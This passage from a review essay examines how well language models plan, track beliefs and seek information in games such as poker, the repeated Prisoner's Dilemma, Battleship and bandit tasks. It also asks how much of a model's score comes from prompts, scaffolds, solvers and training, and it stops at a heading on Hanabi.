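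The reasoning models probably did better with red and blue rounds because the extra probabilities gave them more evidence for telling the two types apart. Acting on its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues take this to mean that the gap between belief and action returns in more complex games. That may be right, but without payoff results for the reasoning models, the finding doesn't extend to how people now use the strongest models.

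Written reasoning strongly affects what a model does next. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss 20B as it reasoned about a move in a maze and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a steering direction to the hidden state produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did.

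The measured gap between belief and action also fell after reasoning, from 0.467 to 0.268, but partly because the probe became less accurate. It identified the model's position in the maze only 13% of the time after reasoning, down from 35%, and the measure attributes more of the loss to uncertainty when the probe's estimates are less certain. The total loss fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

In another experiment, a reasoning model's mistakes often began with what it believed about its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed strategies. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked which strategy the opponent was using and what the model would do. The model's belief about the strategy tended to change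 before its choice of action did.

Reasoning helped against an opponent who always cooperates, raising the probability of the best action (defecting) from 0.27 to 0.83. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best action is to cooperate, and reasoning lowered its probability from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's reasoning ended on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier. The model didn't always need to identify the opponent to act well. It recognised a random opponent only 26% of the time but gave the best action a probability of 0.87, because it tends to defect when unsure.

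The tit-for-tat result also involves planning. The model could see only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat is indistinguishable from a player who always defects. The model's belief about its opponent may be as good as the evidence allows, but the model can test it by cooperating once. This costs one point if the opponent always defects. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, it gains about 3.6 points on average, given the payoffs and the 70% chance of another round, because the two can return to cooperating. If those are the only two possibilities, the test is worthwhile whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 22%. A model that puts that probability at 30% and keeps defecting has failed to look ahead, even if 30% is the right estimate.

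### Lookahead inside a network

The best evidence that a neural network can learn to look ahead comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search program, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line. They also showed that the network's choice depended heavily on its activity at the squares where future moves would land. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

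The network doesn't always play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The lookahead was still working, and in 97% of the puzzles the network rated its winning chances higher after the right move than after the one it chose. Later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is a clearer case of failing to act on available information than the matrix games, because the intervention identifies a likely cause and corrects most of the failures.

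However, Leela learned from the results of a search program, and chess has no hidden information. The evidence for language models concerns much simpler tasks. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply much the same test as Nainani and colleagues, which requires an internal representation of a later word to cause that word and shape the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the Qwen3 models whose internals they studied, the largest (14 billion parameters) usually got this right, while the smallest always chose "a". Strengthening the internal features for the later word made "an" more likely in models that had failed.

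The same models planned little when writing rhyming couplets. The larger ones often had the rhyme ready before starting the second line, but the rest of the line showed little sign of leading up to it. Size isn't the only factor, since *What's the plan?* (2026) could change the coming rhyme by steering Gemma2 9B at the line break, but not by doing the same to the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

Choosing "an" to fit "accountant" is choosing a word to suit a later one, but the later word comes immediately after and involves no uncertainty. The Stop/Go game would allow a closer test. Before the first move, researchers could use a probe to look for the value of going on, which is 3 if the player will see the card and 1 if not. They could then replace that value with the one from the other version of the game. If this made the model switch between Stop and Go, the model would be choosing its first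 move using an internal estimate of a later decision that accounts for what it will know by then.

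## How much of a score comes from the prompt and the tools?

Researchers can intervene inside a model only if they have access to its hidden states. With most commercial models, they can change only the prompt, the reasoning budget, the tools and the software that passes moves back and forth, though sometimes they can also train the model further. Using any of these to bring out what a model can do is called elicitation, and the software around the model is called its scaffold.

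A failure under one prompt is weak evidence about what a model could do. For example, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from none to the highest cut its losses to GTO Wizard AI by more than two-thirds. A success with a lot of help may be due to the help rather than the model. The more of the decision a scaffold makes, the less we can learn about the model from the score.

### Clearer prompts and longer reasoning

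The most basic help a prompt can give is an accurate description of the game, but evaluators don't always provide one. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* tested models on limit hold'em, which is Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Its example prompts describe each player as receiving exactly one private card, but then list two, the correct number. It's unclear how much this error hurt the models' play, but bad play after such a prompt is hard to interpret.

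The same paper argues that models often fail to act on their own reasoning. In one clear example, GPT-4o held a king and a ten, concluded that it should call, and folded. The example that the paper uses to illustrate the gap is less convincing, because the model's action matched its reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B held the two of clubs and the ten of hearts, misread them as suited and close in rank, concluded that it should raise, and raised. A clearer description of the cards might have helped Qwen2.5-3B, but GPT-4o had reached a reasonable decision and didn't carry it out.

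Prompts can also suggest how to think. Suspicion-Agent, a system from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to reason about what its opponent was thinking. It did better at Leduc poker than NFSP, a program that learns by playing against itself, but worse than the equilibrium solver CFR+. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o later finished ahead of NFSP by 41.5 and 34 chips over 100 games with an ordinary prompt. Newer models may not need this instruction, but with so few games, the result may also be luck.

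Longer reasoning leaves the whole decision to the model, so any gain can be attributed to the model, but the gains get expensive. Provost and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 at its two highest reasoning settings. The higher setting cost $1,041 instead of $288 and improved the score from −18.2 to −16.0 bb/100, a difference of less than half its standard error. In Shadarevian and colleagues' generated games, all four model families did better with more reasoning, but only one gain was statistically significant.

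More reasoning may improve play without improving planning. *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, an informal blog post by weyxie, reports that more reasoning also helps with a decision on the river in poker. No more cards are dealt after the river, so most of the benefit there probably comes from better beliefs and arithmetic.

### Memory

A model that keeps notes can adapt to its opponents, but the notes can also mislead it. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) gave each model a notebook of up to 16,000 characters that it could rewrite after every hand. They compared sessions that started with notes from an earlier session to sessions that started with an empty notebook. Each session lasted 20 hands, and every player began with 1,000 chips.

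Over ten pairs of sessions for each model, GPT-5.4 averaged 115 more chips a session with the old notes than without them. Kimi K2 averaged 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 about 43 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant. Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used its notes well, Kimi K2 relied too much on outdated ones, and Claude was unaffected. The data don't support that distinction, since the statistical evidence for an effect is slightly stronger for Claude than for the other two. If the effect on GPT-5.4 is as large as measured, confirming it would take about 27 pairs of sessions.

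The software also gave opponents aliases that stayed the same only within a session. A note about one player's bluffing could therefore refer to someone else in the next session, which would make old notes less useful however well a model used them. Replacing the notes with equally long ones from an unrelated table would show whether the content of the notes matters.

### Expert rules

PokerSkill, the scaffold Li and colleagues built from expert rules, does much more of the analysis for the model. Before each decision, an ordinary program classifies the model's hand into one of 23 classes. It also labels the shared cards, the betting so far (about 60 patterns after the flop), the player's position and the size of the stacks relative to the pot. It then uses these labels to select advice from a library written by experienced poker players on the research team. Before the flop, for example,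 the model gets a table of recommended actions for whichever of 12 situations applies.

The program also gives each hand a budget for betting and another for calling. The betting budget left at any point is

$$B_{\text{left}} = B(h,c)-\sum_t w(a_t)$$

where *B*(*h*, *c*) is the starting budget for hand class *h* in context *c*, and *w*(*a*ₜ) is the weight of each earlier bet, which grows with its size relative to the pot. A bet of three-quarters of the pot has a weight of 1. In an ordinary pot, a pair made with the highest shared card starts with a budget of 3 if the player's other card is as good as possible. A pair made with the third-highest shared card usually starts with about 1, so after one such bet the program offers only checks and perhaps small bets.

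Finally, the program lists the reasonable actions with suggested bet sizes, and the model picks one. In one printed example, the model holds a five and a four and needs one more card for a straight. The list has a single entry, a bet of a quarter of the pot, and the model bets roughly that. Before the flop in the same hand, the only reason it gave for raising was the table of recommended actions.

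With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Across three models, losses fell by 49% to 61%. Li and colleagues also ran the rules without a language model, always taking the first action on the list. This player lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 on its own. The table gives all results in bb/100, ± one standard error.

| Model | Alone | With the rules | Gain from adding the rules to the model | Gain from adding the model to the rules |
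|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 7.5 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 | 12.4 ± 5.3 | 5.2 ± 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 | 8.3 ± 7.0 | 4.5 ± 6.7 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules do equally well alone, so each adds the same amount when the two are combined. For the two Claude models, the rules seem to contribute more than the model does. Only GPT-5.5 improved on the rules by clearly more than chance would explain.

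Even this split may give the models too much credit, because always taking the first action is a crude way to use the list. A better comparison would be a player that picked from the list at random, or a small, cheap language model. If a small model with the same rules also lost about 6 bb/100, GPT-5.5's better judgement would have added little.

Li and colleagues describe the ± in their main results as one standard error, but an appendix defines it as a 95% interval. One standard error is much more plausible, because a 95% interval would mean that the rules-only player's results varied less from hand to hand than those of a player who always folds.

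They also say that AIVAT reduces variance about 30-fold, which would make their 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 without it. Provost and colleagues, who run the benchmark, claim only a tenfold reduction, equivalent to 50,000 hands. The comparison above doesn't depend on which figure is right, because its standard errors come from the AIVAT-adjusted results.

PokerSkill runs no solver during play, but its rules contain much of what poker players have learned from solvers. The rules also do some of the planning, since their budgets determine how to spread bets over several rounds, but they lack lookahead. Li and colleagues describe hands where the model bets on the flop and the turn, then faces a raise on the river with too little budget left to continue. Each bet was acceptable under the rules, but neither the rules nor the model had accounted for the raise. Li and colleagues read a selection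 of costly hands, so their analysis doesn't show how often this problem occurs or how much the model loses because of it.

### Solvers as tools

A solver can supply the move itself. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* proposes ToolPoker, a system that adds a solver to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model describes the position in a query, and the reply contains the equilibrium action, the hand's chance of winning and the hands each player is likely to hold.

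The model first imitated 5,000 examples in which a solver chose the move and GPT-5-mini wrote the explanation. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It received +1 for matching the solver's move and −1 for any other, plus rewards for correct formatting and successful queries. The table shows the chips won over 100 games against equilibrium programs.

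| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc poker | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained with a solver's help, but no solver during play | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| ToolPoker without the reward for matching the solver | −54.5 | not reported |

One hundred games is a small sample, so differences of a few chips mean little, but the large differences are still informative. A program that only copied the solver's moves would break even on average against an equilibrium opponent, so ToolPoker's score mainly shows that the model learned to query the solver and copy its moves.

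With access to the solver but no reward for matching its moves, the model lost almost as much as it had with an ordinary prompt. Even the full version sometimes described the position wrongly in its query, or received the right move and played another. The second error is a very simple case of a gap between knowing and doing, since the model only had to repeat a move it had just read.

### Writing a program that plays

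A model can also write a program that does all the playing. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker bots, refine them in five stages and enter them in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The best models' bots tended to play in a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker models' bots were more defensive. According to the project's code repository, *huskyholdem bench*, the score is the money won, so it depends partly on how much the worst bots lose. *LLM Skirmish* (2026) applies the idea to a real-time strategy game, where models write code to fight battles and can revise it between the five rounds.

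In these tests, the model writes a program before the game starts, and the program chooses the moves. A program that works through the opponent's possible hands and looks ahead is planning, even if the model would play badly itself. If the program only bets strong hands and folds weak ones, it isn't planning, though the model might have been able to write one that did. An evaluator can read the code to see whether the program plans, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is planning when it makes the decisions itself.

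Lehrach and colleagues supplied the search program that used Gemini 2.5 Pro's simulators, so the lookahead came from their program rather than from the model. A bot that a model writes from scratch is better evidence that the model understands how to plan, although the model could still be adapting poker code from its training data.

### Training the model itself

Training changes the model itself but still leaves every decision to it. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training directly with prompting, using games in which a few players have a hidden role and the majority tries to find them by talking and voting. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, played one team, and the much larger Gemma-3-27B played the other.

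For the prompting condition, GPT-5 analyzed records of Qwen3-4B's games and wrote a strategy guide for each game. For the training condition, Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in games they had won. It then went through 180 rounds of reinforcement learning, with winning or losing as the main reward. In this stage it controlled only one seat, and frozen copies of the earlier version played as its teammates. Training used three games and left three others for testing.

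| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins in the three training games | Wins in the three other games |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy guide written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation of winning players | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The strategy guides added about 6 percentage points on average across the six games, far less than training did. This doesn't show that prompting is weak in general, because a model this small may be unable to make much use of a guide. PokerSkill's advice helped halve the losses of much stronger models.

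Imitation raised the win rate by 23 points in the training games but by only one in the others, as would happen if the model had memorised moves. Reinforcement learning carried over better to the other games, but the 54.4% is a favourable figure because He and colleagues report the main run at the point where it did best on those same three games. A second run with the same settings had fallen to 38.1% by that point, no better than the untrained model. Ten lighter runs, each tested at a point fixed in advance, averaged 45.8%, so a more realistic estimate of the gain over the untrained model is about 7 points.

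Continuing the main run to 240 rounds raised the model's win rate in the training games to 85.6% but lowered it in the other games to 44.7%. Some of its new habits were plainly bad. In The Resistance, hidden spies win by sabotaging missions, but the model sabotaged only 60% of its missions as a spy after 240 rounds, down from 98% after 180.

He et al. also trained a smaller and a larger model from the same family. After training, all three models won 81% to 82% of the training games, although the largest has about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the other three games, the smallest won 36.7% and the largest 55.6%. Once a model has trained enough on a game, its score there may therefore be a very poor measure of its general ability.

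Training can also improve a model's explanations more than its play. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that trained with a solver's help played Leduc poker without one. Another language model rated its principled reasoning at 1.93 out of 2, compared with 1.80 for OpenAI's o4-mini. But over 100 games against each of four poker programs, the trained model lost an average of 40.5 chips and o4-mini lost 2.6. In one hand, the trained model explained that calling was the optimal action when the rules didn't allow a call.

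Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind teaches new abilities or makes existing ones easier to bring out. If it mostly brings out existing abilities, the untrained model could already do more than its 33.3% score suggested, but if it teaches new ones, the model that scored 81.1% is in effect a different model.

### Separating the model from its help

An evaluator who wants to know how much a model contributes can plan the comparison in advance:

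- **Fix the prompts, tools and training length first.** The evaluator can tune them on practice games, then leave them alone. He and colleagues' two main runs differed by 16 points on unfamiliar games at the same stage of training, so choosing the better one afterwards would change the conclusion.
- **Test the model alone, the scaffold alone and the two together.** The combined score minus the scaffold's is what the model adds, and the combined score minus the model's is what the scaffold adds. The scaffold should also play with random choices from its list of actions, and with a small model making the choices.
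- **Remove one kind of help at a time.** For PokerSkill, runs with only the description of the hand, only the advice and only the shorter list of actions would show which of these the model needed.
- **Keep the budgets and the information equal.** Each version of the model should get the same reasoning allowance, number of attempts and knowledge of the game. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) does this for the card game Exploding Kittens, where language models see the same information and choose from the same list of moves as programs trained for the game.
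- **Include games that nobody used to build the scaffold.** Adapting PokerSkill to a generated card game would mean writing new hand classes and budgets. The evaluator should report how much expert work that took, because the experts would be doing part of the planning.
- **Change a rule that matters only later in the game.** In Stop/Go, that rule is whether the dealer shows the card. If the scaffold's recommendation already changes with that rule, the scaffold is doing the lookahead. If only the model's choice changes, the model is.

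Playing enough hands is affordable if PokerSkill's rules, which cost almost nothing to run without a model, play most of them. Suppose GPT-5.5 adds 5 bb/100 to the rules, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this. If GPT-5.5 with the rules and the rules alone play equal numbers of hands, each needs about 12,500. At around 30 cents a hand, GPT-5.5's share costs roughly $3,800. If the rules alone play 50,000 hands instead, GPT-5.5 needs only about 7,800, which cost roughly $2,300.

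## Do models seek out the information they need?

Information can be hidden even when no opponent is hiding it. A robot may not know which drawer holds the cups, and a chemist may not know which of thousands of compounds will work. Since there is no opponent to bluff, an evaluator doesn't need a game-theoretic equilibrium. The test is whether an agent makes an effort to get information because it could use that information to decide what to do.

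### What is a look worth?

Suppose a prize worth 10 is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and the player may open only one box. Opening A right away wins 6 on average. Before choosing, the player can pay for a hint that names the right box 80% of the time. Following the hint wins 8 on average, so the player should buy it at any price below 2.

That difference is the value of information. For a possible observation *o*, an action *a* and a payoff *u*,

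$$\text{VoI}=\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a E[u\mid a,o]\;-\;\max_a E[u\mid a]$$

The look doesn't change the player's belief on average. It points to A 56% of the time, raising the probability of A to 0.86, and to B 44% of the time, lowering it to 0.27. The weighted average is still 0.6. As *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains, waiting for evidence pays because a later decision can depend on it. A look that can't improve the decision is worth nothing, even if it carries some information:

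| How often the look is right | Average payoff after looking | Value of the look | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 0.97 |

(One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.)

A model that never looks still wins 60% of the time, which a benchmark would show as moderate skill. Success rates can also favor a model that looks when it shouldn't. If the look costs 3, a model that buys it wins more often but nets only 5 on average, while a model that opens A without looking nets 6. A good test would vary the price and accuracy of the look and check that the model buys it only when it is worth the price.

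### Asking good questions

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, turned the board game Battleship into a test of this kind. A player has up to 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8×8 board, and can put up to 15 yes-or-no questions to a partner who sees the whole board. They score each question by its expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}=H\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H(\varepsilon),\qquad H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

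Here *p* is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the probability that the partner answers incorrectly. With ε at 0.1, the best question is equally likely to get a yes or a no and gains 0.531 bits. The last column of the box table comes from the same formula.

Llama-4-Scout, a small open model, wasted 18.5% of its questions on things it could already have worked out, and GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. People and GPT-5 rarely did this. Grand and colleagues had software pick the most informative of several questions the model proposed. This nearly eliminated the wasted questions but raised the two weaker models' targeting scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) by less than 0.03. When software also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782. GPT-5 scored 0.716 on its own. The weaker models' bigger problem was therefore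 turning answers into good shots.

The software decides when to ask a question by looking one step ahead. It estimates how likely the best shot would be to hit after the question, multiplies that probability by 0.95, and asks only if the result is higher than the best chance now. A question therefore has to raise the chance of a hit by about a twentieth of its current value. Without this rule, the weaker models used nearly all their questions, mostly at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions and kept some for later, when hits and misses had changed what was worth knowing.

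Nobody has computed the best strategy for the whole game, so GPT-5's result shows only that it plays about as well as the 42 people in the study. The partner's errors were also unintentional. In BrainKing, an earlier game that Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?*, some answers may be misleading, so the player also has to judge which to believe.

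### Poor evidence or poor conclusions?

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a task with a known optimum. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in each round, then names the biased one. If the player first presses button A and it shows red, the probability that A is biased rises from 0.25 to 0.375. If it shows green, the probability falls to about 0.06.

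A perfect player names the right button in 67.8% of games. People and the best models both did so in about 61%. To find out why players fell short, Guiomar and colleagues replaced each player's final answer with the best answer that the player's own evidence supported. Any shortfall that remained came from pressing the wrong buttons, while the part that disappeared came from drawing the wrong conclusion.

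Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but it reduced the loss from badly chosen button presses by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people did, but every model lost more than people did from badly chosen presses.

This is good evidence that the models gather information badly, but a perfect score wouldn't have shown that they were planning. The optimal strategy in this task is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one, and a player could do that out of habit.

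### Settling too early

Presses in the button task earn nothing, but each pull in a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, earns a payout and gives the player information about that machine. A player who settles on a machine too early may never find the best one. The standard algorithm UCB avoids this by adding a bonus to each machine's average payout, with larger bonuses for machines it has tried less often.

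The survey of earlier work in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and others in which language models rarely explored reliably. Later reasoning models behaved more like people in simple bandit problems but still struggled in more complex ones. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models explored better when the prompt told them to, and GPT-4 then had the lowest regret. Without that instruction, models often committed early to a poor machine.

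Players with the same average regret, relative to always pulling the best machine, can behave very differently. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. A player who spends 30 of 100 pulls on the worse machine loses 3 on average. A player who locks onto one machine at the start, and picks the wrong one in three runs out of ten, also loses 3 on average. *DORA Explorer* (2026) therefore also measures the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best machine in the second half. That share would be 30% for the second player, and zero for the first if they had finished exploring by then. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) similarly questions whether models trained on bandits learn to explore, since their regret may fall even if they don't.

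*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that penalize players for settling early. In one, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, the player explores a tree in which some branches start well but don't lead to good results. With 36 queries, programs of a few lines reached 94% of the maximum in both tasks. GPT-5, without its reasoning mode, reached 85% on the curve and 58% in the tree.

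The traps affect these scores as much as general ability does. With 60 queries, the small Qwen3-4B reached 95% of the maximum in the tree and GPT-5 only 77%, probably because the way Qwen searches happened to suit that tree. Better evidence that models settle early comes from splitting the same number of queries between several separate runs. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that this improved the models' results, and proved that it can't help an optimal player in these tasks.

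### Testing something new or testing again

*Explore or Confirm?*, by Karim and Keon (2026) of the company Xstendyl, tests the newest models. The model has 15 rounds of four measurements each to find the best of 160,000 protein variants, each written as a four-letter code. Measurements are off by about 7%, so a high reading may be luck. The model can test a promising variant again or try a new one, but 93% of variants don't work at all, and the software rejects requests to measure those. The model's score is the true value of its final pick, which can be at most 8.76.

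| Player | Re-tests, generated data | Final pick | Re-tests, real protein (GB1) | Final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The fixed rule tries variants one letter away from the best it has found so far and re-tests that best variant at a set rate. The rule isn't optimal, but it had an advantage over the models because Karim and Keon chose its re-testing rate after seeing which rate worked best. The differences are small on the generated data and very large on the real protein, though GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over the rule there is uncertain.

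DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 2.4 different variants in its 60 measurements of the real protein. Losing track of past readings doesn't explain this, since a running summary of them changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points. A list of untried variants reduced re-testing in all three models that did too much of it, and on the real protein it closed most of the gap to the fixed rule for DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models seem to have run out of ideas for what to try next. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the generated data, where it often picked a winner based on a single reading.

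A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it explores. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), 92% of the reasoning models' texts mentioned exploring, but the strength of the stated intent to explore did not correlate with how new or rare the models' choices were. Training a model to complete tasks may also make it explore less effectively. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the important places and objects when freely exploring text-based worlds before such training, and 18.8% after it.

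### Checking an assumption

Agents also need to notice when an assumption may be false. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built five tasks with hidden faults. For example, a robot arm always lands a fixed distance from where the agent sends it, or the command "left" moves a robot right. Their system, InfoSeeker, prompts the model to run small experiments before it plans. The systems they compared it with learn about a fault only when a plan fails.

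The headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from one condition, the faulty arm with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where success rose from 6% to 80%. With GPT-4o, success in the same condition rose only from 12% to 22%. Across all six altered conditions, InfoSeeker averaged 53% success with Gemini, compared with 18% for the best rival system, and 40% with GPT-4o, compared with 24%.

One of these tasks tests almost only whether an agent looks for missing information. The agent has to stack blocks without knowing what is in its inventory, which it can inspect. InfoSeeker with Gemini succeeded in 62% of trials. Even when Fang and Ke warned the rival systems about the uncertainty, the best succeeded in only 28%. These older models could look when told to but didn't do so unprompted. Fang and Ke don't report an optimum, so it's unclear how many of InfoSeeker's experiments were worth running.

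Guessing can work as well as checking. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan only from what they have seen with agents that fill the gaps with assumptions and plan all the way to the goal. Both solved about the same number of problems. In a maze of nine rooms, accurate statistics about the layout let the guessing agents finish with around 40% fewer calls to the model, though with more failed moves.

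The guessing agents that wrote a formal description of the maze treated these statistics almost as facts. But a route that relies on three independent connections, each 83% likely to exist, has only a 57% chance of existing. Guessing may still be sensible in this maze, because a wrong guess leads to just one failed attempt, but the same habit would be dangerous where failures have serious consequences.

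Committing to several moves at once also gives an agent fewer chances to use what each move reveals. *Evaluating LLM Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, a 2025 workshop study, has models produce longer sequences of actions at each decision. It also compares observations written in plain language, structured symbols, and a mixture of the two. *State Design Matters* (2026) reports mixed evidence that structured formats help.

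### Keeping track and knowing when to stop

*SeekerGym* (2026) gives a model the summary of a document and has it search for the remaining passages. Every model found more when the software removed duplicates from the record of earlier results, and more still when it provided privileged information about what was missing. Part of the failure therefore came from not keeping track of what had been found and what was still missing.

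*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models in small mazes. The models saw only the area around them, but software kept a map for them of everything seen so far. Reasoning models reliably reached the goal, but their routes were longer than the shortest possible, which took 24 to 26 moves. This comparison is too strict, because the shortest route is worked out from a complete map, and even a perfect explorer without one would sometimes enter a dead end.

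Deciding when to stop looking requires the same calculation as deciding whether to look at all. In the box example, suppose the player can buy up to two looks at 0.5 each. If the first look points to A, a second isn't worth buying, because A will remain the better choice whatever the second look shows. If the first look points to B, a second could change the choice and is worth about 0.73, so the player should buy it.

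Small models don't seem to use what they find to decide when to stop searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), which mainly tests models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, agents kept searching after judging their results useless. Qwen3-8B stopped sooner when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Agents that knew their step limit tended to stop when they reached it.

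### Letting a search program decide

Tru-POMDP (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) is a planner for household robots in which a language model suggests what might be true and a search program chooses the action. The robot gets a vague request, such as to prepare the kitchen for a party, in a room with up to 29 closed cupboards, drawers and appliances.

GPT-4.1 first lists which objects the person may want, where each should go and where the hidden ones might be, and gives each alternative a weight. Multiplying the weights produces a belief over complete possibilities. If cups are wanted with weight 0.7 and are in the cupboard with weight 0.6, that combination gets 0.42 before the program rescales the weights to add up to one. When the robot opens the cupboard and finds no cups, the program deletes every possibility that placed them there. If too little weight remains (less than 0.3, for example),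 GPT-4.1 suggests new possibilities to make up the rest.

The program then simulates sequences of actions and what the robot would see after each, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Opening a cupboard takes time, but the simulation includes the better choices the robot could make after looking inside. The program therefore accounts for the value of information without a separate rule for exploring.

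Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks. When GPT-4.1 chose actions directly, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on tasks involving three or more objects, and about 40% with a fuller description of the problem. Tru-POMDP did better at every level of difficulty. The tasks have no known optimum, but GPT-4.1 did worse than every other version of the system when it received the same weighted possibilities as Tru-POMDP and chose the action itself. This suggests that at least part of the error lies in choosing actions. Sobotka and colleagues had a similar result with smaller models, whose payoffs didn't reliably rise when the prompt included an accurate belief.

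The design requires people to write down each action's effects and cost, which is feasible in a simulated kitchen but harder elsewhere. Stronger models may also need the search less. In Battleship, GPT-5 did not benefit significantly when software chose its questions or shots.

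## What changes when players must cooperate, persuade or deceive?

A robot looking for cups can ignore what anyone else thinks, but in many games the most useful information comes from other players, who choose what to reveal.

Suppose two partners face two hidden cards, one safe and one a bomb. The first partner looks at both and points at one. The second then turns a card over, and both win if it is safe. They always win if they both take pointing to mean "choose this one", or if they both take it to mean "avoid this one". If they follow different conventions, they always lose.

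Each shared convention is an equilibrium. There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the first partner points at random and the second ignores the pointing. They win half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Kuhn poker also has many equilibria, but this causes little trouble because when one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy for player 1 earns the same against every equilibrium strategy for player 2. Partners have no such guarantee. If the second partner thinks pointing means "choose this one" with probability *p*, their best chance of winning is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the rules don't determine *p*. An evaluator has the same difficulty, because the probability that the indicated card is safe is 1, 0 or ½ depending on the equilibrium.

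Conversation makes this even harder, because how much players should trust a claim depends on how often liars make it. A win may therefore come from good planning, persuasive writing, skill at spotting liars or good teammates.

### Hanabi

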